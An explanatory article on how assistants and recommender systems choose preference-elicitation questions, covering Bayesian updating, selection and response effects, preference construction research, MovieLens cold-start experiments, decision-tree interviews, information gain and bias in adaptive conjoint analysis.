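# Whether an assistant that chooses its own questions shapes the preferences it infers

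## What it means for a question to shape a preference profile

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking. Market researchers and recommender systems have done it for decades, and language-model assistants now do it in conversation. It is most needed at a cold start, when a system must serve a user it has no data about. A film service can then show every new user the most popular titles, or it can ask each one some questions. MovieLens, a film recommendation website, asks new members to rate some films as they register. People abandon a registration that takes too long, so the system has to rely on only a few answers.

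The assistant uses those answers to build a preference profile, which is its estimate of what the user wants. *PrefDisco* (2025), a benchmark for assistants that tailor their reasoning to the user, defines this profile formally. For each attribute of a reply, such as the amount of jargon in a medical explanation, the profile holds a value (how much jargon the user wants) and a weight (how much jargon matters to them relative to other attributes, such as empathy). The benchmark uses separate notation for the user's true profile and the inferred one because the assistant never observes the true one. At each turn, the assistant either asks about another attribute or stops and replies based on the inferred profile.

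An elicitation policy is the rule that picks the next question based on the questions and answers so far. The simplest policy is a fixed list that every user gets in the same order. In adaptive elicitation, later questions depend on earlier answers, so someone who says she hates horror films gets no more questions about horror. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and Gray, 2026) describes a current adaptive system in which a language model conducts the conversation and a statistical procedure selects the questions. In simulated tests on investment portfolios, the system reduced regret, which measures how much worse the recommended option is than the best one for that user. It did so within the first few exchanges, and more consistently than earlier methods or a language model alone. Adaptive policies waste fewer questions, but they also let a user's first answers determine what the system later learns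 about her.

### From an answer to a profile

A standard way to turn answers into a profile is Bayesian updating. The system starts with a prior, a probability for each taste the user might have. After an answer it computes a posterior, the revised probability:

P(taste | answer) ∝ P(taste) × P(answer | taste)

To calculate the posterior probability of each taste, the system multiplies the taste's prior probability by the probability that a person with that taste would give the observed answer, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. An answer therefore changes the profile only to the extent that people with some tastes are more likely to give it than people with others.

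Suppose a film service gives each new user a 20% chance of liking documentaries and asks only about action films. Suppose also that 60% of people like a given action film, whether or not they like documentaries. If a user says she likes one, the case "likes documentaries" has weight 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12, and the case "does not" has weight 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48. After rescaling, the chance that she likes documentaries is 0.12 / 0.60, which is still 20%. Ten more such questions would leave it there, even if she loves documentaries and answers every question truthfully.

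One question about documentaries would have changed the profile substantially. If 90% of documentary lovers and only 10% of other people would answer yes, a yes raises the estimated probability that the user loves documentaries from 20% to 69%, which is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08).

If a fifth of new users like documentaries, 20% is a fair estimate given the system's data, though it describes this user poorly. The harm comes from how the service uses the estimate. If it recommends only titles with an estimated chance above 50%, it will never show her a documentary, and so will never record her watching one.

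Truthful answers can even push the profile the wrong way. Suppose the system's model gives documentary lovers a 30% chance of liking an action film and everyone else a 60% chance. If our user truthfully says she likes an action film, her documentary score falls from 20% to 11%.

An adaptive policy can also infer different preferences for people who share a taste. In the earlier case where the two tastes are unrelated, the policy might first ask about action films, then ask more about them after a yes or ask about documentaries after a no. Of two people who love documentaries equally, the one who also enjoys car chases would get a documentary profile of 20%, and the other would get 69%. A fixed list without documentaries would have been equally wrong about both.

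### Three effects and how to tell them apart

The documentary lover's case is an example of a selection effect. The profile depends on which questions the system asked, even though every answer is truthful and the user hasn't changed. Similarly, if a host asks a guest only whether she eats meat and whether she eats fish, she can truthfully say yes to both, and the host never learns that she would rather have vegetables.

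A response effect occurs when the wording, order or starting point of a question changes the answer but not the lasting preference. For example, someone who is asked "You loved it, didn't you?" as a film ends may well say yes, then call the film dull the next morning when a friend asks what they thought of it.

Preference change means that questioning has a lasting effect on what the person prefers. For example, a colleague asks a woman which kind of coffee bean she prefers. She has no idea, but she starts to pay attention, and a year later she will not drink instant coffee.

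A profile holds only a number, so it cannot distinguish a selection effect, a response effect and a change in preferences, but further questions can. If there is a selection effect, a truthful answer to the question that the policy left out corrects the profile, and the user's answers to the old questions stay the same. If there is a response effect, randomly chosen halves of the users answer differently when they get the same question in two wordings, and the difference disappears when everyone later gets one neutral version. If the difference persists on the neutral version and also appears in what people watch or buy when the assistant is not involved, their preferences have changed. Asking the same people before and after is not enough to show this, because tastes drift anyway. The test also needs a randomly assigned comparison group that the assistant did not question or questioned differently.

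*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI developers adopt checks survey researchers have long used: repeating items in later sessions, rewording them and shuffling their order, because a genuine preference should stay the same across these changes. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains language models on people's ratings of their replies. For 18.6% of prompts in the rating data the paper examined, leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful.

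Consistency checks miss errors that arise when people understand a question differently. For example, one rater might take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and each might answer consistently. Both are truthful, but a profile that pools their answers under one label is wrong about at least one of them. Catching this error requires finding out how people understood the question.

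The format of a question also matters, even when nobody is steering the user's answer. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the instructions that people wrote for an AI agent with choices that the same people made. As few as two choices predicted their preferences as well as the written instructions did, largely because people had trouble putting what they wanted into words. Many also mistakenly chose the less accurate method. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found a similar gap in a public dataset of 1,396 people who first said how much seven attributes of AI replies mattered to them and then rated actual replies. Their stated priorities revealed little about which concrete features led them to rate a reply highly. An assistant that asks "what matters to you?" may thus build a different profile of the same person than one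 that asks "this or that?"

### Accident, aim and training

The result is the same 20% whether a developer leaves documentaries off the list by oversight or a film service leaves them off because it has none to sell. The user's answers don't show whether the influence was accidental or served an aim. To find out, one has to look at how the policy came about and who gains from the result.

An engineer can write the policy by hand, for instance as the rule "ask about the genre on which users disagree most". Developers can also train the policy by running many conversations, scoring each one with a numerical reward, and adjusting the policy towards the questions that scored well. Training can produce an omission that nobody decided on. If the reward favours short conversations and few users like documentaries, a policy that never mentions documentaries may score very well. If the reward counts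 purchases instead, questions that lead people to describe themselves as wanting whatever is in stock will score well, whether or not anyone at the company intended that. A hand-written policy can have the same slant, but someone can look for it by reading the rule.

### Whether there is a preference for the profile to match

The documentary example assumes that the user already has a taste, which the profile either matches or misses. Many psychologists doubt that this is true in general. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic retells an old joke about three baseball umpires. One calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic argues that preferences are often like the third umpire's pitches, because people construct them while answering.

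The best-known evidence comes from gambling experiments, some of them run in a Las Vegas casino. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered players pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The riskier bet gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both bets are worth nine chips on average, and players chose them about equally often. Players then named the lowest price they would accept for each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% set a higher price on the riskier one.

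Slovic's explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount to be won and adjust downwards, usually not far enough, while people choosing pay more attention to the odds. A system building preference profiles would record a liking for safety if it asked these players to choose, and the opposite if it asked them for prices. Slovic declines to treat either answer as the true one. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding by controlling for a long list of possible flaws, but they still found the reversals.

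*Constructive Consumer Choice Processes* (Bettman, Luce and Payne, 1998) extends the idea to shopping. People can process only limited information, so they often lack well-defined preferences and construct them using whatever strategy suits the task. Lichtenstein and Slovic add in *The Construction of Preference*, a later collection that shares its title with Slovic's article, that the cues people use to do this sometimes mislead them. If people do construct preferences this way, then on some questions they have no preference until someone asks, and a profile can't be accurate or inaccurate about it before then. Slovic quotes with approval the advice that people who design surveys on environmental values should work as architects of those values, not as archaeologists. He also reports the philosopher Douglas MacLean's worry that doctors, on this view, help construct the preferences they then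 respect, and must somehow do so without dominating the patient.

Defenders of the thesis acknowledge its limits. Slovic applies it to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. Someone who has taken her coffee black for twenty years does not construct a preference when a waiter asks about milk. Bettman and colleagues concede that "preferences are not always constructed".

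Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008), in *The Synthesis of Preference*, think that the concession should be much larger. Siding with the marketing scholar Itamar Simonson, they argue that laboratory studies choose tasks likely to produce construction and so exaggerate it, and that people bring lasting dispositions to a choice even when the product is new to them. A child who has never eaten chocolate may already have a disposition towards sweet things, which becomes a preference for chocolate over broccoli at the first taste. They also revive a formula from Amos Tversky and Simonson that makes room for both camps:

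V(x, S) = v(x) + θ · g(x, S)

Here V is the value a person puts on option x when it appears among the set of options S. The stable part is v(x), g(x, S) is the part that depends on the surrounding options, and θ is the weight of that context. With θ at zero, people have the fixed preferences of economic theory. The larger θ is, the more the profile depends on how the system put the question. The formula doesn't give the size of θ in a particular case, and Kivetz and colleagues admit that it is hard at present to test whether a particular choice came from a disposition or from the moment. *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), a reply to Simonson, denies that the two views conflict. That seems fair up to a point, since a person who builds her answer from the same considerations each time will give the same answer.

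Another option from economics is Plott's discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have coherent preferences but need practice and incentives to find out what they are. Braga and Starmer (2005) examine this view in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*. On this view, reversals like those in the casino are errors in reporting a preference, not evidence that people lack one. In support of it, some experiments eliminated the reversals by putting people in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But harsh penalties could also teach people to be consistent without uncovering any existing preferences.

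How stable a preference is seems to depend largely on experience. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) contrast a man buying his first baby stroller, who cannot tell whether a heavy one is sturdy or just clumsy, with a mother who has pushed a heavy one and will only look at light ones. They then studied how people form preferences among unpleasant noises, where nobody had preferences to begin with. Students who had to choose between noises with trade-offs (louder but shorter, or worse but better paid) developed stable preferences fastest. In two further studies, making choices, and making them repeatedly, also made preferences more stable. A series of "this or that?" questions is the same kind of exercise, so if a user's answers are steady by the end, answering the questions may have made them so.

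So when the system has a cold start, the user may or may not already have preferences. The documentary lover knows what she likes but hasn't been asked. Other new users, like the man with the strollers, don't yet know what they want. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater and let them request examples or an explanation whenever they could not answer. Every participant asked for help at least once. They could state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% after an explanation. The study was small and counted any written preference as a success. It did not test whether different examples would have led to different preferences, or whether the stated preferences would last.

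A response effect is hard to distinguish from a preference change in users who had no preference before they were asked. Someone who had never thought about necklines, for example, had no earlier preference that could have changed or stayed the same. Researchers can still check whether her answer lasts, and whether different questions would have left a similar person with a different lasting taste.

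## How cold-start systems choose what a new user must rate

Film services can mostly avoid the problem of unformed tastes by asking new users about films they have already seen. But the services still have to pick a few films to ask about from a catalogue of thousands. They then use collaborative filtering, which finds members whose ratings resemble the new user's and predicts that she will like what they liked. The films a service asks about therefore determine which members it can match her with.

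### Rules that treat every newcomer alike

The simplest rule picks films at random. It favours no taste over another, but most people have seen only a few of the films in a large catalogue, so they can't rate most of the ones they are asked about. A short random list can also miss a small genre. If 2% of the titles are documentaries, a list of thirty films will contain no documentaries about 55% of the time.

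The popularity rule picks the films with the most ratings. Most newcomers can rate these films, but their ratings may not distinguish one person from another. In *Getting to Know You*, Rashid, Albert and colleagues (2002) asked what a system could learn from one more person who likes *Titanic* if everyone likes it. The rule also leaves minority tastes unmeasured, just as the questions about action films missed the documentary lover's tastes.

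The entropy rule picks films that divide opinion. Entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is, in bits:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of people who give answer a, and the sum runs over all possible answers. If the answers are "like" and "dislike", a film that half its viewers like has an entropy of 1 bit, one that 90% like has 0.469 bits, and one that everyone likes has 0 bits.

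The drawback is that a film with only two ratings, one star and five stars, counts as highly divisive even if hardly anyone has heard of it. When Rashid and colleagues piloted the rule, two people each had to look through several hundred films to find ten they could rate.

An obvious fix is to multiply a film's entropy by the chance that the user has seen it, which gives the expected number of bits per request. Suppose 5% of users have seen a film and half of them like it. Asking about it yields 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 bits on average. If 80% have seen another film and 90% of them like it, the entropy is only 0.469 bits, but asking yields 0.8 × 0.469 = 0.375 bits on average, more than seven times as much.

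The calculation treats "not seen" as uninformative and assumes ratings contain no noise. In practice, someone who has seen none of twenty famous horror films is probably not a horror fan, and a person in a bad mood may give a film two stars instead of three.

The combined rule gives little-known films low scores. A film that only 5% of users have seen can score at most 0.05 bits on a like-or-dislike question, while a film that 80% have seen scores 0.065 bits even if 99% of its viewers liked it. If the only films that reveal a taste for documentaries are little-known, a system using this rule will almost never ask about them.

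In the MovieLens data, popularity varied so much more than entropy that the rule combining them chose nearly the same films as popularity alone. Rashid and colleagues therefore replaced the number of ratings with its logarithm, which gives a film with 10,000 ratings twice the weight of a film with 100, instead of 100 times the weight.

### Rules that follow the user's answers

The item-similarity rule starts with a general page of films. Once the newcomer has rated one, the system looks for other films that people who rated it also tend to have rated. If she rates *Ghostbusters*, the next page shows films that other *Ghostbusters* viewers have seen. The aim is to find films she can rate, whether or not she liked them.

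The rule collects mostly favourable ratings, because people tend to watch films they expect to enjoy. The average MovieLens rating was close to four stars out of five. *Batch versus Sequential Active Learning for Recommender Systems* (De Pessemier, Vanhove and Martens, 2021) discusses this self-selection bias, which makes it hard for a system to distinguish what a user dislikes from what she hasn't tried. One rule in the paper's comparison asks about the items the system expects her to like least. She is less likely to know those items, so more of the questions go unanswered.

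In a decision-tree interview, the next question depends on the user's answers so far. *Bootstrapping recommender system and method* (Koren, Lempel and Golbandi, 2013), a patent assigned to Yahoo, describes an interview that starts by asking about *The Royal Tenenbaums*. A user who likes it is asked next about *Armageddon*, while "dislike" and "unknown" lead to other questions. Each point in the tree corresponds to a group of existing users with the same answers so far, and the system predicts the new user's rating of any film from that group's average rating of it.

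An algorithm builds the tree in advance from old ratings. At each point it tries every film as the next question, divides the group by their ratings of that film, and computes the error that would remain:

Err(film) = e²(like) + e²(dislike) + e²(unknown)

Each e² term is the sum of the squared differences between a subgroup's ratings of a film and the subgroup's average for that film. The system asks about the film that splits users into subgroups with the lowest total error. For example, suppose four people gave a certain war film 5, 5, 1 and 1 stars. Their average is 3, and the squared errors add up to 16. A question that separates the people who gave it 5 stars from those who gave it 1 reduces the error on that film to zero, while a question that puts one of each in both subgroups leaves it at 16.

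Every rating counts equally in this sum, so a film with 50,000 ratings can influence the choice of questions far more than a film with 50. The tree therefore tends to ask questions that predict opinions of well-known films. The method also pulls the averages of small groups towards those of larger ones:

prediction = (sum of the group's ratings + λ × parent's prediction) / (number of ratings + λ)

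The parent is the larger group one step up the tree. The patent suggests 200 for λ. If 50 people in a group give an obscure film 4.5 stars on average and the parent's prediction is 3.5, the system predicts 3.7. This keeps a few ratings from swaying the prediction too much, but it also understates a real minority taste. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that such predictions tend to "play it safe". They suggest subtracting most of a film's overall average before ranking, so that films this group likes unusually well move up the list.

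### Information gain and the value of information

The entropy of an answer measures how hard it is to predict, which may have little to do with the taste that the system wants to learn about. Expected information gain measures how much a question should reduce uncertainty about that taste:

IG(question) = H(taste) − Σ P(a) × H(taste | a)

The system calculates how much uncertainty about the user's taste would remain after each possible answer. It averages these amounts, weighting each by how likely the answer is, and subtracts the average from its present uncertainty.

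In the earlier example, 20% of users love documentaries, and 60% like a certain action film, both among those who love documentaries and among those who don't. The question about the action film has an entropy of 0.97 bits, close to the maximum, but it has zero information gain about whether a user loves documentaries.

The answer to the documentary question is easier to predict. If 90% of documentary lovers and 10% of everyone else say yes, 26% of all users will say yes, which gives an entropy of 0.83 bits. The entropy rule would therefore select the action question. But the documentary question reduces uncertainty about whether the user loves documentaries from 0.72 bits to an average of 0.36, a gain of 0.36 bits. A yes increases this uncertainty because it moves the estimated probability from 20% to 69%, which is closer to 50%. The average still falls because a no moves the estimate to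 about 3%.

A designer must decide which tastes the profile covers before the system can compute a gain. If the profile doesn't cover documentaries, the system gains nothing by asking about them.

The value of information is a stricter standard. It measures how much better the system's decision is likely to be once it has the answer:

VOI(question) = Σ P(a) × [best expected result after answer a] − [best expected result now]

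Suppose the service must recommend either a documentary, worth 1 to someone who loves documentaries and 0 to anyone else, or a popular comedy worth 0.5 to everyone. Without asking, it recommends the comedy, for an expected value of 0.5. If it asks and the user says yes, it recommends the documentary instead, for an expected value of 0.69. If the user says no, it stays with the comedy. With a 0.26 chance of a yes, the expected value of asking is 0.26 × 0.69 + 0.74 × 0.5 = 0.55, so the question is worth 0.05.

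If the comedy is instead worth 0.7 to everyone, it beats the documentary even if the user answers yes, so neither answer changes the recommendation. The question still has an information gain of 0.36 bits, but its value for the decision is zero. The same is true if the service has no documentaries. A system that selects questions by their value for its current decision may therefore never record a taste that would matter later, when the catalogue changes or another service uses the profile.

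Rashid and colleagues credit David Pennock and Eric Horvitz with proposing a value-of-information calculation for recommenders in 2000, but say they knew of no published test of it.

Bu and Small (2018), in *Active Learning in Recommendation Systems with Multi-level User Preferences*, take a middle course. They represent a user's taste as a list of numbers and use Fisher information, a measure of how precisely answers would pin those numbers down. Their method picks the set of questions Q that minimises

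Tr[(I_Q + λI)⁻¹ I_S]

I_Q is the information that the questions provide, and I_S shows which aspects of taste matter for predicting the user's opinion of the rest of the catalogue. I is the identity matrix, λ is a positive constant that keeps the estimate stable, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of the result. The formula favours questions about aspects of taste that affect many predictions. If the catalogue holds few documentaries, the formula gives little weight to the aspects of taste that distinguish documentary lovers from other users.

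Their system can also ask about whole categories, as in "Do you like science fiction novels?" A user can answer without knowing any obscure title, so category questions are one way to reach tastes that the combined rule misses. The method beat several widely used alternatives on synthetic data and on data from Yelp, a business review site.

### The MovieLens experiments

Rashid and colleagues compared six techniques: random choice, popularity, entropy, popularity combined with entropy, item similarity, and the method MovieLens was already using, which they called Classique. Each Classique page showed one film from a hand-picked list of popular titles, and the rest were random.

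They began with an offline replay, which simulates sign-ups using old ratings. They took 7,335 members with at least 200 ratings each and hid all of those ratings. Each rule then "presented" 30, 45, 60 or 90 films to each member. The system received the member's rating for any film they had rated and assumed they hadn't seen the others. The researchers used the recovered ratings to predict the member's remaining ones and measured the mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and actual stars. They left out Classique because it had shaped the data.

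Choosing films by item similarity was by far the best way to find ones that members could rate, and choosing by pure entropy was the worst. Popularity combined with entropy gave the most accurate predictions for a given number of films shown, with popularity alone close behind. Pure entropy predicted very poorly because it collected so few ratings.

With 57 ratings per user, choosing films by item similarity predicted about as well as choosing them at random did with eight. Rashid and colleagues suggest that the similarity rule had concentrated on clusters of similar films. After a Star Trek fan rates one Star Trek film, the system asks about the others, and she probably likes most of them. It could have predicted those ratings from the first one, and it learns nothing from them about the rest of her taste.

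The live trial lasted ten days. MovieLens showed new members pages of ten films until they had rated at least ten. Members who agreed to try an experimental method got one of three rules for choosing the films, and those who declined got Classique. Of the 351 people who joined, 302 finished.

| Rule | Joined | Finished | Average pages needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 91 | 81 | 1.9 |
| Item similarity | 92 | 82 | 2.3 |
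| Log popularity × entropy | 92 | 79 | 4.0 |
| Classique | 76 | 60 | 7.0 |

The averages cover only people who finished, so they understate the effort the slower rules required. With popularity or item similarity, more than 90% of those who finished did so within five pages. But under every rule except popularity, at least one person looked through more than 200 films. Because the Classique group had chosen not to take part in the experiment, Rashid and colleagues treated it only as a rough baseline.

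The trial measured effort but not accuracy, because new members had no later ratings to check the predictions against, so the evidence on accuracy comes only from the replay. From both, Rashid and colleagues judged that popularity balanced effort and accuracy well. Combining popularity with entropy improved accuracy but required more effort, while item similarity reduced effort but lost more accuracy than the other strategies.

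### Replacing the fifteen ratings

MovieLens later required 15 ratings before it would make personal recommendations. In 2014 GroupLens, the University of Minnesota research group behind MovieLens, asked how many its algorithms needed. It hid most of some users' past ratings and compared three common algorithms with two simple baselines, a film's average rating and that average adjusted for how generously the user tends to rate.

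On most measures, even the best algorithm needed two or three ratings to beat the plain average and at least four to beat the adjusted one. An algorithm based on similarities between films needed at least 13 ratings to predict more accurately than the plain average, and with 19 it still did worse than the adjusted one. The most dependable algorithm, a form of matrix factorisation (which describes users and films by a few shared numerical traits), also gave the least personalised recommendations of the three. So a system can predict a new user's ratings fairly well while recommending mostly the same films it recommends to everyone else.

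GroupLens then replaced the 15 ratings, which usually took more than five minutes, with a choice among groups of films. An algorithm formed the groups, and the screen showed three sample films and three descriptive tags for each. A newcomer might choose a group like "Disney animation" instead of rating *Frozen*, *The Lion King* and *Bambi* one by one. The system assigned her the typical ratings of experienced users who preferred the same group.

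GroupLens tested the new process in a simulation and with users. The process took less than half as long as the old one, and users judged their first recommendations more useful. But it did slightly worse on the usual measure, the accuracy of predicted ratings, because choosing a group doesn't reveal whether someone rates generously or harshly. That matters little to a person who wants a good film for the evening.

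The shorter process also relies more on guesswork. If a user picks animation, the system assumes she shares the typical opinions of animation fans about everything else, including documentaries. If her opinions differ from theirs, her profile will be wrong until she rates something that reveals the difference.

### How much decision trees improve accuracy

Researchers usually report results for decision trees as root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared prediction error, which gives large errors more weight. Koren and colleagues report that running five trees side by side, which puts five questions on each screen instead of one, reduced RMSE from 0.9725 to 0.9656 on one dataset, an improvement of about 0.7%. With 30 trees it fell to 0.9622, and with more it levelled off at around 0.9617. They warn that other datasets could give entirely different values.

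Parallel trees help because the user is more likely to know at least one of the films. When combining the trees, Koren and colleagues weighted each "like" on a user's path at 5, each "dislike" at 1 and each "unknown" at only 0.02. These weights, which they tuned to reduce prediction error, suggest that "unknown" answers provided very little information.

*Learning Multiple-Question Decision Trees for Cold-Start Recommendation* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2013) found that trees with one question per step often sent more than 80% of users down the branch for the answer "unknown" at each split. At that rate, more than a quarter of users would answer six questions without expressing an opinion. The system would still give them profiles, based on the average tastes of other people who hadn't rated those six films.

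Sun and colleagues built a decision tree that asks up to four questions on each screen, and timed 76 people using different versions. A screen with one like-or-dislike question took 4.4 seconds on average and a screen with four took 10.4, so each question took less time when several were asked together. The new trees predicted ratings better than the older single-question trees for the same number of screens. For the same number of questions, the two differed little early on, but the single-question trees stopped improving after six or seven levels, when too few past users were left in each group. The gains were small in absolute terms. On the MovieLens data, the plotted errors for all the methods lay between about 0.916 and 0.928.

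The people in the timing study did not judge the recommendations, and one example in the paper shows why their judgments might have been useful. A user liked *Lost in Translation*, *How to Lose a Guy in 10 Days* and *Miss Congeniality*, disliked *Pulp Fiction*, and didn't know the other four films. Her top recommendations were *Indiana Jones and the Last Crusade*, *The Sixth Sense*, *The Green Mile*, *Life Is Beautiful* and *Toy Story*. She might well enjoy all five, as most people would.

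Another approach fits the questions and the profiles together. *Handling Cold-Start Collaborative Filtering with Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes functional matrix factorisation, which alternates between rebuilding the tree of questions and re-estimating the taste profile attached to each point in it. The user's profile is then a function of her answers to the interview.

Adapting to a user's answers helps more on some datasets than on others. De Pessemier and colleagues used ratings of jokes and books to compare choosing all the items at once with choosing them one at a time. Choosing one at a time gave the most accurate recommendations on dense data, where each user has rated a large share of the items, as with the 100 jokes. The differences between the five selection rules were small.

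### What offline replay can show

Most of these accuracy figures come from offline replay, which is inexpensive and lets researchers reject bad rules without wasting anyone's time. Its findings on effort also held in the MovieLens trial, where choosing films by popularity or by item similarity again gave people films they could rate.

Replay also isolates selection effects. Every rule draws on the same people's stored ratings, so the order of the questions can't change anyone's answers, and nobody's taste can change. If two rules produce different profiles of the same person, the difference must come from which films the system asked about. Because the ratings are fixed, replay can't reveal a response effect or a preference change.

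Testing a profile against existing ratings also can't show how wrong it is about things the user never rated, because the test covers only films that people chose to rate. Suppose a documentary lover has rated 200 films, four of them documentaries, and a profile misses her ratings by two stars on each documentary and by 0.7 stars on everything else. Her average error is 0.73 stars, barely worse than the 0.70 it would be if the profile predicted documentaries as well as other films. If she has never rated a documentary, perhaps because the service never showed her one, the average error is 0.70 and the score doesn't reflect the mistake at all.

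Missing ratings also cause problems in the simulated interview. Sun and colleagues followed standard practice and counted every unrated film as "unknown", though the user may have seen it without rating it. Real new users may therefore be able to answer more questions than the simulated ones.

Gharahighehi, Nakano and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise and Attribute-Aware Decision Tree-Based Preference Elicitation for Cold-Start Recommendation*, compared ways of choosing questions using Yahoo! music data on 1,701 listeners, with missing ratings filled in. A decision tree that could ask about both artists and genres beat the best fixed list, which ranked items by a mixture of entropy and popularity. From the thirteenth question on, a tree that asked only about artists did better. Genre questions thus seem most useful at the start, when a newcomer is still willing to answer.

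The study also found that asking listeners to choose between two items worked better than asking about one. But the researchers inferred these choices from old ratings instead of having listeners make them. Where a listener had disliked one item and never rated the other, they assumed she would pick the one she disliked, which is doubtful. The study also dropped every artist with fewer than 500 ratings, so its scores don't measure how well any rule detects a taste for obscure music.

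Zhao (2025), in *Breaking the Cold-Start Barrier*, compared nine fixed rules with three policies trained by reinforcement learning. The data were a year of purchases and returns at the Dutch retailer De Bijenkorf, so the errors are not comparable with those for star ratings. The ranking matched results from 2002. Averaged over four list lengths, entropy alone had an error of 0.569 and popularity alone 0.469. The best fixed rule, which combined popularity with how evenly purchases and returns were split, had an error of 0.457. The trained policies reached about 0.43, but their lead over the best fixed rule was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

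The trained policies could choose only among the 200 most popular of 242,020 items, which Zhao notes might limit personalisation for customers with niche preferences. As Zhao describes the set-up, the policies' input recorded which items the system had shown but not how the customer had responded. If so, the policies learned a good order for a fixed list and could not tailor the questions to individual customers.

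Zhao also reports that in an earlier study of the same data, by Giannikis and colleagues, choosing lists of ten items at random gave an error of about 0.378, lower than the trained policy's. Customers had no recorded interactions with most randomly chosen items, and the error is low when a customer has interacted with none of the items shown. A rule can therefore score well by choosing items with which customers have no recorded interactions.

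### Popularity bias in the resulting profiles

Recommending popular films has an advantage in these tests that it might not have with real users. In *Diagnosing LLM-based Rerankers in Cold-Start Recommender Systems* (2026), a plain list of popular films put a relevant title in the top ten for 26.8% of test cases, compared with 0.8% for the paper's own system, which used a language model to reorder a shortlist. The paper attributes part of the gap to a poor shortlist. Another part came from the test itself, because the films people had recorded liking tended to be fairly popular.

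Rashid and colleagues described how this imbalance can reinforce itself. Popular films are easier for a system to recommend, so more people see and rate them there, which makes them even easier to recommend. The researchers feared that the popularity rule could eventually produce a service that recommends only generic hits. They worried that item similarity might instead divide users into small groups that rate very few of the same films.

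They did not measure either outcome, and later comparisons of selection rules measured prediction error, effort or satisfaction with the first recommendations. None of them measured how much a profile understates a minority taste because the interview did not cover it. The way the rules work gives good reason to expect this bias, but its size is unknown.

Rashid and colleagues recommended mixing a few random films into every list. Each random film adds some effort for the user, since she probably hasn't seen it. But her ratings of those films would let researchers check the profile independently of the selection rule, which they can't do with the old logs.

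## Whether choosing questions from earlier answers biases the estimate

A bad mood can lead a user to rate a film one star lower than she otherwise would. If the system uses that rating to choose its next question, the error affects both what it records and what it asks. This can distort her profile even if she answers honestly and her tastes never change.

Suppose a user's true liking for documentaries is 0 on some scale, and each of her answers is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. The system stops if her first answer is high, but if it is low, the system asks again and averages the two answers.

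| Answers | Probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1/2 | +1 |
| −1, then +1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| −1, then −1 | 1/4 | −1 |

The average estimate is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × (−1) = +0.25. Her answers favor neither side, so a system that always asked once, or always asked twice, would get 0 on average. This one averages higher because it asks again only after a low answer, so only low answers can be corrected.

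### How evenly matched questions inflate estimates

Market researchers encountered this problem in conjoint analysis, which asks people to compare products with different features and estimates each feature's partworth, or how much it adds to a product's appeal. Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, studied a widely used version called adaptive conjoint analysis (ACA). ACA first asks people how much each feature matters to them, then shows them pairs of products and asks how strongly they prefer one to the other. It picks pairs that seem almost equally attractive based on earlier answers, in the hope that people will think harder about close comparisons. This criterion is called utility balance.

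Hauser and Toubia first analysed a product with only two features. Suppose a handle on a laptop bag is worth 3 to someone and a pocket is worth 2. The first question compares a bag with only the handle to a bag with only the pocket. An exact answer would be 3 − 2 = 1, but suppose the person's answer is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low.

If she answers 3, the pocket looks like the less valuable feature. The system next asks for a comparison that differs only in the pocket, because that looks like the closest one available. Her second answer is right on average, so the system estimates the pocket's value at 2. It then adds the first answer to estimate the handle's value at 5.

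If she answers −1, the handle looks less valuable, and the system asks about it instead. The handle gets its correct value of 3 on average, and the pocket gets 3 + 1 = 4.

Averaged over both cases, the handle's estimate is 4 and the pocket's is 3. Both are too high by 1, which is a third of the handle's true value and half of the pocket's. The general result has the same form. If w₁ is the larger partworth, w₂ the smaller one, and e the error in the first answer, then

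average bias in each estimate = E[e × 1(e ≥ w₂ − w₁)]

The term 1(...) equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise, so the formula replaces the very low errors with zero before averaging, which makes the average positive. The proof in the technical appendix to *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* shows that the two features have the same absolute bias, so the bias is proportionally larger for the smaller partworth.

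Hauser and Toubia compare this to the winner's curse in auctions. When several companies bid for an oil field of uncertain value, the winner is usually the one that overestimated it most. Similarly, when a system looks through hundreds of possible questions for the most evenly balanced one, it tends to pick one that looks balanced partly because of errors in earlier answers. The next answer then shows a stronger preference than the system predicted, and the system raises its estimates.

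In one simulation, 1,000 people with identical tastes each answered twenty adaptive conjoint analysis (ACA) questions about ten features. The errors in their answers averaged zero. A feature with a true partworth of 10 got an average estimate of 11.8, about 18% too high, and one with a true partworth of 100 got 111.6, about 12% too high.

The bias inflated some partworths by a larger percentage than others, which matters because a company cares about how features compare. The feature "lower price" had a small partworth and so a large proportional bias. Researchers use the price partworth to convert the others into dollars, so the simulated customers seemed to care more about money than they did. Their true willingness to pay for the most valuable feature was $150, but the estimate was $142. A manufacturer relying on this estimate would have wrongly left the feature out if adding it cost $145.

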